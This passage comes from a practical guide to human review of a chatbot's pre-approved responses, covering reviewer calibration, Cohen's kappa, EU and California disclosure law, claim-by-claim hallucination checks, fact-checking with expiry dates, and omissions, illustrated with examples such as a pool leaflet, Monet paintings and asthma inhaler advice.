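Written rules define each fault and give examples of borderline cases, but nobody can foresee every such case, so reviewers practise in calibration rounds before the main review. They judge the same 50 or 100 responses without consulting each other, compare their answers and discuss the differences. The team then adds its decisions to the rules. The next round should use new responses, because people remember the answers they have just agreed on. It should also contain a higher proportion of faulty responses than the batch. If 3% of the batch is faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain only about three faulty responses, which is too few to practise on.

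Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, explain that Suzy's developers made decisions of this kind with a panel of seven experts. The panel noticed that Suzy was too quick to assume what a user wanted. After discussion, they agreed that Suzy could do this in some cases, such as when a user asked where to get a pill to prevent HIV, but should otherwise ask for more information first. A general rule with a concrete exception, like this one, is much more useful to a reviewer than an instruction to "respond appropriately".

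Some disagreements come from different attitudes to risk, and clearer wording won't remove them. Four of the panel's experts each read 50 test messages that a language model had written based on real patients' questions, some of which hinted at suicidal thoughts. For each message, they judged whether Suzy should give its safety disclaimer, a scripted text on how to reach human help, by answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". The experts differed in how much risk they would tolerate and in how they would handle possible self-harm.

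The team chose the more cautious approach, so Suzy gives the safety text when a message seems risky and asks a further question when the meaning is unclear. But someone who mentions an ordinary craving and receives emergency numbers may stop confiding in the chatbot. Caution does less harm when reviewers decide whether to approve a response, because a model can easily write another if they reject it.

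The experts gave their answers independently, then saw one another's answers with names attached and discussed the main disagreements. Answering independently first keeps a senior colleague's opinion from influencing everyone else's. However, each expert had a different set of 50 messages, so the study can't show how often two of them would have disagreed about the same message. Including the same 20 messages in all four sets would have provided a rough estimate.

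### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose that reviewers A and B judge the same 200 responses, and that each either accepts or rejects every one.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 180 | 6 | 186 |
| **A rejects** | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| **Total** | 186 | 14 | 200 |

They agree on 188 of the 200, or 94%, but most of the agreement is on responses that almost anyone would accept. A third reviewer who accepted all 200 without reading them would still agree with A 93% of the time.

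Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Each reviewer accepts 93% of the responses and rejects 7%. If they decided at random at these rates, both would accept 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.49% of the responses and both would reject 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49%. Chance agreement is therefore 86.98%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.8698) ÷ (1 − 0.8698) = 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The reviewer who accepted everything would have a kappa of 0 with A.

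Between them, the two reviewers rejected 20 responses, but both rejected only eight of the same ones. Working alone, either reviewer would have approved six responses that the other rejected.

Kappa is imprecise with so few rejections, and a common approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.79. It also depends on how many responses the reviewers reject. If each had rejected half of the 200 and they had still agreed on 94%, kappa would have been 0.88. A team should therefore not compare kappas from batches with very different rejection rates, or use one value as the pass mark for all of them. It should calculate kappa separately for each of the three questions, since two reviewers may agree about facts and disagree about what is offensive. Even when kappa is 1, both reviewers may have missed the same faults.

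### Settling disagreements and signing off

In adjudication, a third person reads each of the 12 disputed responses with both reviewers' reasons and decides whether to accept it. The team can add these decisions to the rules. At the same rate of disagreement, the adjudicator would have 180 responses to settle in a batch of 3,000, which would take nine hours at three minutes each. The team could instead reject everything that either reviewer rejects. In the example, this removes 20 of the 200 responses and needs no adjudicator, but some of the 20 are probably sound. This policy is sensible for remarks about pizza, which are easy to replace, but it works less well if the rejected response was the only one for an important question.

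One named person should then sign off the batch, after confirming that every response has a final verdict and that nobody has left a referral open. For each response, the team should keep:

- the exact approved text, and the model's original if someone edited it
- the situations in which the chatbot may use it
- the source text, with its date or version
- each reviewer's name, answers, verdict and date, and any decision by an adjudicator or expert
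- the model and instructions that produced it

First-AID already stores both the model's text and the edited version, and it lets a second person revise the first person's work. A team can use these records to find every response that relies on an outdated leaflet or that a particular careless reviewer approved. After a complaint, a company can also use them to show what care it took, which Air Canada failed to do before the tribunal.

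### What human review changes in law

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires an organisation to disclose that AI generated a text if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an amendment to the Act gave some providers more time to add machine-readable marks to AI output but did not delay this duty.

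The duty may not cover a chatbot's responses at all. The Commission considers a text published if a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated people can access it, whether at once or one after another. It excludes a news summary that a chatbot generates for the one user who asked for it, and this puts much live generation outside the rule. An approved response may reach thousands of users one after another, which looks more like publication, but the Commission doesn't discuss this case. The duty also depends on whether the subject is a matter of public interest. Advice on asthma or tenants' rights could qualify, but a remark about someone's favourite food would not.

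For the exception to apply, the Commission expects someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system check the text is not enough. The organisation should also publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility. The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, so a chatbot that has a live model reword approved responses for each user could lose it. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

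Article 50(1) separately requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Review before release does not clearly remove this duty. The Commission makes an exception for AI-written replies that people have properly reviewed and sent themselves, as the main party to the conversation. That exception fits a member of staff who works from drafts, but in a chatbot with an approved set of replies, software sends them. Simple rule-based replies fall outside the duty, so a chatbot that only matches keywords to fixed text may be exempt. A chatbot that uses a language model to interpret messages has a much weaker case for exemption.

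California's narrower rule for health care, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. In an online chat, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed it as existing law in August 2026.

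These requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. Review by crowd workers or ordinary office staff therefore does not qualify, however careful it is. The law does not specify whether a provider may read a response once, before release, and have the chatbot send it to many patients. The wording seems to allow this if every patient receives exactly the text the provider read. The argument is weaker for a template, because the provider has not read the completed message.

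Many approved responses may not need the exemption. The law defines clinical information as information about a patient's health status, excluding administrative matters such as appointments and bills. General advice on using an inhaler may not count as clinical information, but a response that interprets the user's own symptoms probably does.

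## Checking for hallucination

The review form's first question is whether the source text contradicts or fails to support any statement in the response. Reviewers can't answer this reliably from an overall impression. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people rate chatbot answers to medical questions as a whole and then judge them section by section. Most of the longer answers with a perfect overall rating contained at least one section with an error. These were factual errors, regardless of whether a source text supported them, but judging one claim at a time also works for finding hallucinations.

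### One claim at a time

The reviewer works through each response in four steps:

1. Split the response into single claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
2. Find the passage in the source text that bears on each claim, and highlight or copy it.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not found.
4. Decide on the response. One contradicted or missing claim is enough to fail it.

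These marks resemble the ones that Amazon researchers used to check models' answers against articles in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026). Their annotators marked whole sentences, and the strictest mark decided the verdict on the answer. But one sentence can mix supported and unsupported claims. In one of their examples, a sentence about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the place, which is in the article, and a figure of over 50,000 casualties, which isn't. A reviewer who splits the sentence into separate claims is less likely to overlook the figure.

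Suppose a user asks the swimming pool's chatbot whether there is a class for people with bad knees. The pool's leaflet has this entry: "Aqua aerobics: Tuesdays and Thursdays, 10 a.m. Suitable for people with joint problems. £7 a class (£5 for over-60s). Book at reception." The model has written this response:

"Our aqua aerobics class is suitable for people with sore joints. It runs on Tuesday and Thursday mornings and costs £5. You can book at reception or by calling 01632 960145."

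| Claim | Passage in the leaflet | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The class suits people with sore joints. | "Suitable for people with joint problems" | Supported |
| It runs on Tuesday and Thursday mornings. | "Tuesdays and Thursdays, 10 a.m." | Supported |
| It costs £5. | "£7 a class (£5 for over-60s)" | Contradicted |
| Users can book at reception. | "Book at reception" | Supported |
| Users can book by calling 01632 960145. | None | Not found |

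The response fails, although three of its five claims are sound. A reviewer is more likely to miss the error in the price, because a search of the leaflet for "£5" will find a match. The phone number may be correct, but the leaflet doesn't confirm it.

The reviewer can correct the price from the leaflet ("£7, or £5 if you're over 60"), but must delete the number unless someone confirms it and adds it to the source text.

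Chen and colleagues also wrote rules for borderline cases. A paraphrase or a simple calculation counts as support. An article dated 1 August doesn't support a claim about a share price on 8 August. Annotators may look up a general term they don't understand, but not a specific event, date or person. One answer described Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer, but the article gave only his name. Annotators should mark this description "not found", even if they know it is correct.

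The protocol in *ragR* (2026), a paper describing software for building and assessing question-answering systems, required annotators to rely on the most literal evidence in ambiguous cases and not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. This strict rule suits answers about prices and policies, but it would reject many harmless paraphrases in small talk.

### Greetings, opinions and questions

The reviewer can skip "Great question!" and "Would you like directions to the pool?" because neither makes a claim to check against the leaflet. In *Mitigating Harms of LLMs via Knowledge Distillation*, Lewis and White (2023) followed the same rule for a virtual guide to COSI, a science museum in Columbus, Ohio, where greetings such as "Welcome to COSI!" needed no source.

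But a question can contain a claim. "Would you like directions to our free car park?" implies that there is a car park and that it is free. Opinions are harder to judge. The museum guide recommended two exhibits as "educational and entertaining", and no single passage supported the recommendation. Lewis and White treated it as common sense and left it in the conversation. Other researchers count any opinion as a hallucination unless it comes from the source text. Even careful reviewers will disagree about such sentences unless they have agreed on a rule. One workable rule is to allow an opinion if it contains nothing that a user could look up or act on.

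Reviewers also need a rule for answers that express uncertainty. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) reports a labelling project in which a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty counted as an ordinary error, not a hallucination. That distinction is useful for studying models, but a pool's reviewers should still reject a wrong price given as "I think it's £6, but I'm not sure", because the user may turn up with £6.

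Reviewers also disagree when a claim interprets the source text. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied this at Cresta, which makes contact-centre software. A language model summed up each customer conversation in a sentence, such as "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage", and annotators judged whether the conversation supported it. Without guidance, two annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.28.

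The researchers then wrote a three-part guideline. Annotators *decompose* the claim into small pieces. They *decouple* pieces with a concrete meaning, such as "plan", from interpretations, such as "chose". Finally, they *detach* the relation between the pieces, in this case that the dentist was the reason for the choice, and check it separately. If any piece lacks evidence, the claim fails. The third part would expose the £5 error, because the leaflet mentions both the class and the price but gives that price only for people over 60.

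Kappa rose to 0.58 with the guideline. The remaining disagreements were mostly about feelings and causes. One customer was "concerned" about a card that hadn't arrived, and annotators couldn't agree on whether this showed "frustration". Shin and colleagues left 31 such cases about sentiment and 53 about relations out of their published data, and kept 410 cases. Kappa then reached 0.82, but only because they had removed the hardest cases.

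A reviewer who has to finish a batch can't skip the claims that are hard to judge, but can often reword them. If reviewers disagree about whether "frustrated" is accurate, changing it to "concerned" can settle the disagreement. If a response says most members choose the annual pass "because it's cheaper", the reviewer can usually delete the reason without removing anything the user needs.

The form's "unsure" option also helps reviewers check for hallucination. *MEMERAG* (2025) describes a pilot in which three annotators checked ten answers and disagreed. After further calibration, the researchers added the label "Challenging to determine" and a flow chart setting the order of decisions. Agreement then rose to 0.81 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa but less affected when most verdicts are the same.

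### Claims about the chatbot itself

Chatbots sometimes claim to have had personal experiences. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) gives the examples of Google's Gemini telling a user, "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!" and Meta AI describing an air conditioner that it "never ended up using". Reviewers need a policy for such claims because the events never happened, so no source text can support them.

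Some claims about a chatbot can be checked like any other factual claim. If a chatbot writes "I can book that class for you," a developer can check whether the software can do so. New York's MyCity chatbot, for example, falsely told reporters that they could use it for professional business advice.

Models probably learned from people to invent experiences. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, audited three collections of conversations used to train chatbots. Crowd workers had written the conversations with a text to draw on. Two linguists judged 200 responses from each collection, counting opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucinations unless the text contained them.

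In the best-known collection, Wizard of Wikipedia, the linguists found hallucinations in 62% of responses. In most of these, only part of the response lacked support. They found hallucinations in 64% and 67% of responses in the other two collections. In all three, more than half of the hallucinations contained something about the speaker, such as an opinion or an experience. Crowd workers who judged 4,000 responses from Wizard of Wikipedia found hallucinations in 74.4%, though they agreed with one another less than the linguists did (a kappa of 0.75 against 0.89).

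Measured rates of hallucination depend heavily on the definition. The sentence "I love surfing" may well be true when a person writes it, but it becomes false when a chatbot learns to repeat it. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked the narrower question of whether a machine could truthfully say a given utterance. People rated about 900 short dialogues from nine sources. In some sources commonly used for training, they judged 20–30% of the utterances impossible for a machine, such as "that movie made me cry". Their ratings differed little between imagining a humanoid robot and imagining a digital assistant.

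Designers differ on whether to allow such lines. Chirpy Cardinal's developers encouraged them, and its template about "one of my favorite things to eat up here in the cloud" at least reminds the user that no person is speaking. Others want to ban them. *Mirages* (2023), a review of human-like language in chatbots, describes a proposal to train models not to claim bodily experiences.

For *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues had ten trained crowd workers go through thousands of conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia and rewrite replies that the source text didn't support. For example, "I absolutely love to surf" became an admission that a "virtual bot" can't surf, followed by a fact about surfing from that text. If the text didn't answer a question, the worker had to admit this and offer something relevant from it.

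The workers changed 84.7% of the chatbot's lines. They also had to change 28.1% of the user's lines, often because those lines no longer made sense as replies to the edited text. Editing a response in an approved set can cause the same problem, so anyone who does so should reread the follow-up question and the responses after it. Three other workers then checked 500 edited lines and found that 5.6% still contained hallucinations.

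People will probably object that the ban makes a chatbot dull. In *FAITHDIAL*, people gave a model trained on the edited conversations 2.33 out of 4 for engagement, compared with 1.72 for the same model trained on the originals. However, they scored only responses they had judged faithful to the source text, so the comparison leaves out the invented anecdotes, which may have been the most engaging lines.

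Even if a team allows playful claims that mislead hardly anyone, such as a chatbot saying it likes pizza, it should forbid claims that could affect a user's decisions. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) includes a mental health chatbot's reply to an anxious user that began, "As a mental health professional, I've worked with many individuals". The invented qualification gives people a reason to trust the advice that follows.

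### Hallucinations in a museum guide and a television manual

The museum guide that Lewis and White worked on originally matched visitors' questions to about 130 scripted answers. They tested two possible replacements: ChatGPT, given instructions and the relevant documents, and a much smaller model they had trained on cleaned-up ChatGPT conversations. They labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them.

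| Verdict | ChatGPT | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 19 | 67 |
| Contains untrue information | 34 | 6 |
| True, but the documents don't support it | 43 | 6 |
| Doesn't answer the question | 3 | 11 |
| Repetitive, or uses the wrong passage | 1 | 10 |

These figures don't show how often either model hallucinated in normal use, because Lewis and White chose the 100 questions on which the models' answers differed most. They also judged a system they had built, and ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2023. The distinction between untrue and unsupported answers is more useful. More than half of ChatGPT's unsupported answers were true, so a reviewer who knew the museum well might have approved them without opening the documents.

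If a response adds a true detail that isn't in the source text, whether to delete it is a separate decision. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examined labels that software produced by comparing answers with a reference text. In one test, the labels wrongly flagged 52.9% of the correct answers when used to find false statements. After the researchers removed the extra details from the answers, the rate fell to 23.2%. Once somebody has verified a useful addition, such as a pool's phone number, it can go into the source text.

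For *Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students in linguistics compared answers about a Samsung television with passages from its manual. They reviewed 100 answers from each of seven models. A majority of the reviewers labelled between 6 and 14 answers per model as hallucinations. GPT-4o had nine, and a small model trained partly on examples of admitting ignorance had six.

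People wrote half of the questions with the manual in mind, and the other half came from public forums. Across the seven models, the students found hallucinations in 20 of 350 answers to the first kind (6%) and in 51 of 350 answers to forum questions (15%). The manual contained answers to fewer than half of the forum questions. One user asked whether the television had an antenna output and holes for a wall mount. The passage mentioned only that an antenna cable could be connected, but the model confirmed the wall-mount holes as well.

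Before review begins, a team can mark the situations for which the source text has no answer, so that reviewers can read those responses first, while still alert. Better still, the team can have the model respond to each of these situations by stating that the answer is not available. Those responses also need checking. One began "No, this document does not mention HDR 10", which a user would probably take to mean that the television lacked the feature.

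The students all chose the same label for only 63% of the answers. For most of the rest, two agreed and their label was used, so a hallucination that only one student noticed could be left out of the results. Majority voting is reasonable for comparing models, but before release, one reviewer who can point to a specific unsupported claim should be enough to stop a response.

### How well people do it, and how long it takes

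Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds. At the end of the training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

Accuracy can also make a reviewer seem better than they are. In the finished collection, 35% of the answers contained hallucinations, so a person who approved every answer would have been right 65% of the time. The work was hard because the source texts were long, averaging 9,300 characters and reaching 94,000. Reviewers should do better when checking a response against a one-page leaflet.

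The *Halluscoring* annotators had an easier task, because they compared each response with a verified answer and the evidence for it. They agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.94 to 0.98. A team can come close to these conditions by attaching the relevant passage to each response, but its reviewers then depend on the person or system that chose the passage.

Cecil and Freedman report a much worse result. Their annotators, a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, each caught only about 20% of the errors that judges later upheld. The judges agreed with 75–87% of the errors the annotators flagged. The annotators looked for false statements without a fixed source text, in answers that averaged about eight sections.

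The 20% does not measure the share of errors that source checking catches, because the judges reviewed mainly sections on which annotators, or an annotator and a language model, had disagreed, and they saw comments that may have swayed them. Still, the medical experts among the judges saw a major error in 35% of their initial judgements.

People sometimes miss hallucinations because they don't open the source. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants evaluating a model's responses could consult the sources behind them, and did so for 46% of responses, or 37% if the model had first asked them clarifying questions. The difference was not significant. Reviewers preparing a batch for release have more reason to be careful than these participants did, but a form that requires a copied passage for every "supported" rating removes the temptation to skip the source.

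Timings are scarcer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that 19 people made 306 judgements in total, spending an average of 27.2 minutes per person, or about 1.7 minutes per judgement. They were right 81–84% of the time. At that pace, two reviewers would need a combined 170 hours or so to check a batch of 3,000 responses, compared with 100 hours at one minute per response. The participants judged whether answers were correct, which may take more or less time than finding support for each claim. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per claim, a response with five claims takes two and a half minutes, and the batch would take a combined 250 hours.

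Passages that a model suggests, as in First-AID, save time only if they are the right ones. When Lewis and White asked ChatGPT to cite its sources while writing the museum dialogues, about a quarter of the guide's lines had no citation, and some citations were wrong. A second request that asked only for the passage produced the right one about 97% of the time in a check of 200 lines. The reviewer still has to read the passage, because a line with a real citation can contain an invented claim.

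### What the check catches and misses

Claim-by-claim checking works best on invented specifics, such as a name, a refund policy or a contact number, because the source text either contains them or doesn't. It can also expose details that a model added to complete a cut-off sentence. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an article on a water polo match broke off after stating that the American team had scored on three of its extra-player shots, and the model's answer said there had been five such shots. The number is plausible, so a reviewer would notice the error only by looking for it in the article.

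It is much harder for reviewers to catch an added claim if they already believe it. A film fan may not notice that the chatbot added Pete Docter's job title, and a pool attendant may not notice that a familiar rule in the response is missing from the source leaflet. Someone from outside the organisation can be a better reviewer because they will need to check almost every claim against the source text.

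When reviewers check a response against a source text, they deliberately pass errors that come from that text. Chen and colleagues told annotators to mark an answer as supported even if it was clearly wrong, as long as the article contained the same error. A response that repeats an outdated price from its source also passes.

The check also misses omissions, such as a caveat left out of Brisa's asthma advice. The students who read the television answers used a separate label for partial answers, which they applied to as many as seven of a model's 100. A response can also be fully supported and still be useless. In the 2022 audit by Dziri and colleagues, a model designed to stay close to its source text hallucinated far less than the others on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42% of its responses were uncooperative, mostly because it copied large chunks of the text without regard to the conversation.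 The form includes a question about other faults to cover these cases.

Some responses, such as jokes, remarks about the weather or general advice that the model wrote from memory, have no source text. A reviewer would mark every claim in them "not found", so the mark can't separate good responses from bad ones. The team can supply a source text and have the model rewrite the response, or cut the response down to sentences that make no claims. If the team keeps the claims, a reviewer has to look for evidence elsewhere.

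## Checking for factual accuracy

To check factual accuracy, the reviewer looks for the best evidence, independent of the source text, on whether each statement is true today. Responses that agree with the source text need this check too, because the source can be out of date, as it was about the pool's £5 price. For responses that the model wrote from memory, this is the only check on the facts.

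### From claim to expiry date

The reviewer works through five steps:

1. Pick out the claims that evidence could settle. The list from the hallucination check is a good start, once the opinions are gone.
2. Rank the claims by how much harm a user could suffer if they are wrong.
3. Choose an authority for each claim, starting with the most harmful.
4. Record the source, its date or version, and the date of the check.
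5. Set an expiry date, after which the chatbot may not use the response until somebody has checked the claim again.

Reviewers can rank claims by considering what a user might do after reading them. An employer who believed MyCity's answer about tips could have broken the law, while believing a wrong fact about pizza does no harm. If a reviewer can't quickly confirm a claim near the bottom of the ranking, deleting it usually takes less work than researching it further.

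The best authority on a claim is usually the organisation whose decision or measurement makes it true. For example, a swimming pool sets its own prices, and a medicines regulator decides which uses of a drug to approve. Other sources copy this information, and their copies can go out of date.

The evidence must also be independent of the source text. If staff copied the January leaflet onto the pool's website, the website will show the same £5 price even if it is wrong. Asking a second language model is no better, since it may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

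### Statements about Monet's paintings

*WhiteTesseract* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often a model gets facts wrong when it answers from memory. In the study, 26 participants wore a headset and talked with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash about ten reproductions of Monet paintings hung in a local gallery. The model had the title of the painting in front of the participant but no document about it, and it answered live in 40 words or fewer.

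Afterwards, three researchers checked the factual statements in 529 exchanges. They first went through some of the answers together to agree on what counted as a factual statement. Each then compared the statements with art-historical literature and exhibition materials, marking them correct, incorrect or unverifiable. They marked a statement unverifiable if no document could settle it, such as a remark about what Monet had felt. They discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus.

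| Painting | Statements | Incorrect | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poppy Field* | 89 | 24 (27.0%) | 12 (13.5%) |
| *Sunset on the Seine* | 202 | 25 (12.4%) | 4 (2.0%) |
| *The Magpie* | 135 | 16 (11.9%) | 4 (3.0%) |
| *Woman with a Parasol* | 247 | 25 (10.1%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| *Cliff Walk at Pourville* | 114 | 7 (6.1%) | 6 (5.3%) |
| *Impression, Sunrise* | 91 | 5 (5.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| *Water Lilies* | 83 | 3 (3.6%) | 5 (6.0%) |
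| *The Water Lily Pond* | 134 | 3 (2.2%) | 3 (2.2%) |
| *Water Lilies Weeping Willows* | 212 | 1 (0.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| All nine | 1,307 | 109 (8.3%) | 37 (2.8%) |

Li and colleagues chose not to calculate an overall rate, so the last row adds up their counts. Most of the errors were wrong dates or wrong descriptions of who or what a painting shows. Errors were more common for some paintings than others, so a team that relies on a small sample could misjudge how common errors are. For example, a team that sampled only answers about *Water Lilies Weeping Willows* would have expected almost no errors.

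The share of faulty responses can be much higher than the share of false statements, because a single false statement makes the whole response faulty. The exchanges contained between two and three statements on average. If 8.3% of statements are false and the errors occur at random, 16% of responses with two statements and 23% of those with three will contain an error.

In practice, the same errors recur. A model that has the wrong date for *Poppy Field* may repeat it to every visitor who asks, and the researchers would count it each time. In a set of approved responses, a reviewer might have to fix that mistake only once. The model they tested also dates from 2024, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

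The tenth painting is missing from the table because the researchers mistakenly entered *The Seine at Lavacourt* under the title of a similar picture, *The Seine near Giverny*, so the model discussed the wrong painting. A reviewer who looked up its statements under that title could have confirmed many of them. Reviewers therefore need to know what the user will be looking at, as well as what the model was told.

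### The world's largest pizza

Chi and colleagues illustrate Chirpy Cardinal with a sample conversation, which a team member made up. In it, the chatbot tells the user that the world's largest pizza came from Rome and measured over 1,200 square metres. GPT-3 wrote such factoids with the help of a knowledge base, and the crowd workers then checked them.

Guinness World Records' *Largest pizza* lists a different pizza, a 1,296.72-square-metre one that the YouTube star Airrack made in Los Angeles on 19 January 2023. According to PMQ, a trade magazine for pizzerias, the previous record belonged to a pizza made in Rome on 13 December 2012. The factoid was therefore true for just over ten years but false by the time the paper on Chirpy Cardinal came out later in 2023.

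Chi and colleagues don't say when the reviewer checked the response. If the check took place before 19 January, the reviewer was right and the approval later became outdated. If it took place later, the reviewer relied on an old source. A recorded date would show whether the team needed shorter expiry dates or better sources.

The error is easy to miss because only the city is wrong. Both pizzas measured over 1,200 square metres. A search for "largest pizza Rome" is likely to find a decade of articles that repeat the claim. It is safer to search for the question the claim answers ("What is the world's largest pizza?") and then open the record keeper's own page. PMQ, for example, took the Los Angeles pizza's area from a Pizza Hut press release, which gave 13,990 square feet, while Guinness lists 13,957.77.

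A reviewer could correct the factoid by changing Rome to Los Angeles, but it would become false again once someone made a larger pizza. A narrower claim, that the Rome pizza is the largest gluten-free one, may last longer. Guinness World Records' *Largest gluten-free pizza* lists it as the record holder, at 1,261.65 square metres. The most durable version includes the date, so that a new record can't make it false: "In 2012, a team in Rome made what was then the world's largest pizza."

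In the next line of the sample conversation, the chatbot expresses regret that people "don't have that in the US", which stopped being true on the same day as the factoid. A search of the approved set for "largest pizza" would not find this line, so the team should attach the expiry date to the fact and list every response that depends on it.

### A correct reading of an outdated guideline

Chatbots can give outdated information about medicines, which is more serious than a stale fact about pizza. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, tested ten chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases in Germany between September 2025 and January 2026. The chatbots wrote their answers live, and the researchers gave each one a single source text, the latest valid German guideline on the disease.

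One answer stated that no JAK inhibitors, a group of anti-inflammatory drugs, had specific approval for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease that mainly inflames the spine. A reviewer checking for hallucination would have been right to pass the answer because it matched the guideline. But the EU had approved the JAK inhibitor Rinvoq for that disease on 22 January 2021, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Procedural steps taken and scientific information after the authorisation*, so the answer was more than four and a half years out of date when the chatbots launched. A user pointed out in a comment that both Rinvoq and a second JAK inhibitor, Xeljanz, had approval.

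The latest edition of a document can thus be years behind the facts. The guideline may still be the best authority on how doctors should treat the disease, but reviewers need the regulator's records to check a claim about approval. Wilhelmi and colleagues also found the opposite problem in answers that were clinically appropriate but came from the model's general knowledge instead of the guideline. They had answers rated separately for clinical correctness and for agreement with the guideline.

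### How long an approval should last

How often a fact has changed gives some idea of how soon to check it again. The European Medicines Agency's record for the drug Rinvoq shows that the official product information changed on 11 dates between January 2021 and May 2024, or about once every four months. Most of these changes would not affect a particular response, but someone has to check whether they do.

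| Claim | Authority | When it could change | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An adult swim costs £6." | The pool's manager | At the next price review | The day of the review |
| "The world's largest pizza comes from Los Angeles." | Guinness World Records | Any day | Six months after the check |
| "Rinvoq has EU approval for ankylosing spondylitis." | European Medicines Agency | After any EU decision on the drug | Three months after the check |
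| "In 2012, a team in Rome made what was then the world's largest pizza." | Guinness World Records | Only if Guinness corrects its records | None |

The intervals in the last column are suggestions. An expiry date limits how long users keep getting an outdated fact. If a team rechecks a claim every six months and the fact changes at a random time between checks, the response stays wrong for three months on average. That may be acceptable for a claim about pizza. For a claim about a drug, the team can shorten the interval or leave the claim out and send users to a page that the regulator keeps current.

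### When every sentence is true

Some faulty responses contain no false sentences. In July 2022, an update to Rinvoq's product information added an interaction with grapefruit. If reviewers had approved a response that June about how to take the drug, it would have become incomplete a month later, even though each of its sentences was still true.

To catch omissions, reviewers need a list of what an answer on the subject must include, because they can't find what is missing by checking only the claims a response makes. Someone who knows the subject should write the list before anyone reads the batch. For an asthma attack, the list might include the type of inhaler, the maximum number of puffs, when to call an ambulance, and a reminder to follow the patient's own action plan.

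The instructions depend on the type of inhaler. Many people with asthma have a blue inhaler that they use only to relieve symptoms. Others have a MART inhaler, which prevents and treats symptoms. Asthma + Lung UK's *Asthma attacks* has separate steps for each, and the NHS's *Asthma Attacks* gives the same doses. The advice also varies with the country and the age of the page. The Asthma Society of Ireland has its own version, and Asthma UK's *Asthma attacks* is an older page from Asthma + Lung UK, published under the charity's former name.

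| Source | Puffs from a reliever inhaler | Puffs from a MART inhaler | When to repeat if no ambulance has come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma + Lung UK | One every 30–60 seconds, up to 10 | One every 1–3 minutes, up to 6 | After 10 minutes |
| Asthma UK (older page) | One every 30–60 seconds, up to 10 | Not covered | After 15 minutes |
| Asthma Society of Ireland | One every minute, up to 10 in 10 minutes (6 for children under six) | Separate instructions | After 10 minutes |

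"Take one puff every 30 to 60 seconds, up to 10 puffs" is correct British advice for a blue inhaler but wrong for a MART inhaler. A reviewer who had found only the older page could also approve a 15-minute wait, citing an apparently excellent source. Asthma UK warned readers that its steps were "not designed for" people on MART, but a model condensing the page into three sentences might cut that warning first.

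A response that is correct only under some condition should state the condition, or the chatbot should ask about it first. For example, the chatbot can ask "Which inhaler do you have?" and use the answer to choose between two approved responses, each correct for a different inhaler.

Drug approvals also vary by country. Switzerland did not approve Rinvoq for ankylosing spondylitis until 23 March 2021, according to Swissmedic's *Medicinal product for the treatment of ankylosing spondylitis in adults* (2021). For two months, the statement "Rinvoq is approved for this disease" was true in Germany but false in Switzerland. Differences within one country are easier to overlook. UKTN (2025) reports that when a consumer group tested six AI tools, some answers failed to explain that certain legal and financial rules differ between parts of the UK.

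The group, Which?, also put a deliberate mistake into one of its questions, asking how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free British savings account, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in too much. Otherwise sound investment advice becomes harmful when it accepts such a mistake, so the reviewer also has to check the claims in the user's message and reject any response that leaves a dangerous one uncorrected.

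Even an accurate paraphrase of some advice is risky, as Cook and colleagues warned about asthma attacks. Suppose a model writes, "If ten puffs don't help, call 999." This is true, but Asthma + Lung UK also tells people to call as soon as they feel worse. A user who is getting worse after three puffs might take seven more before calling.

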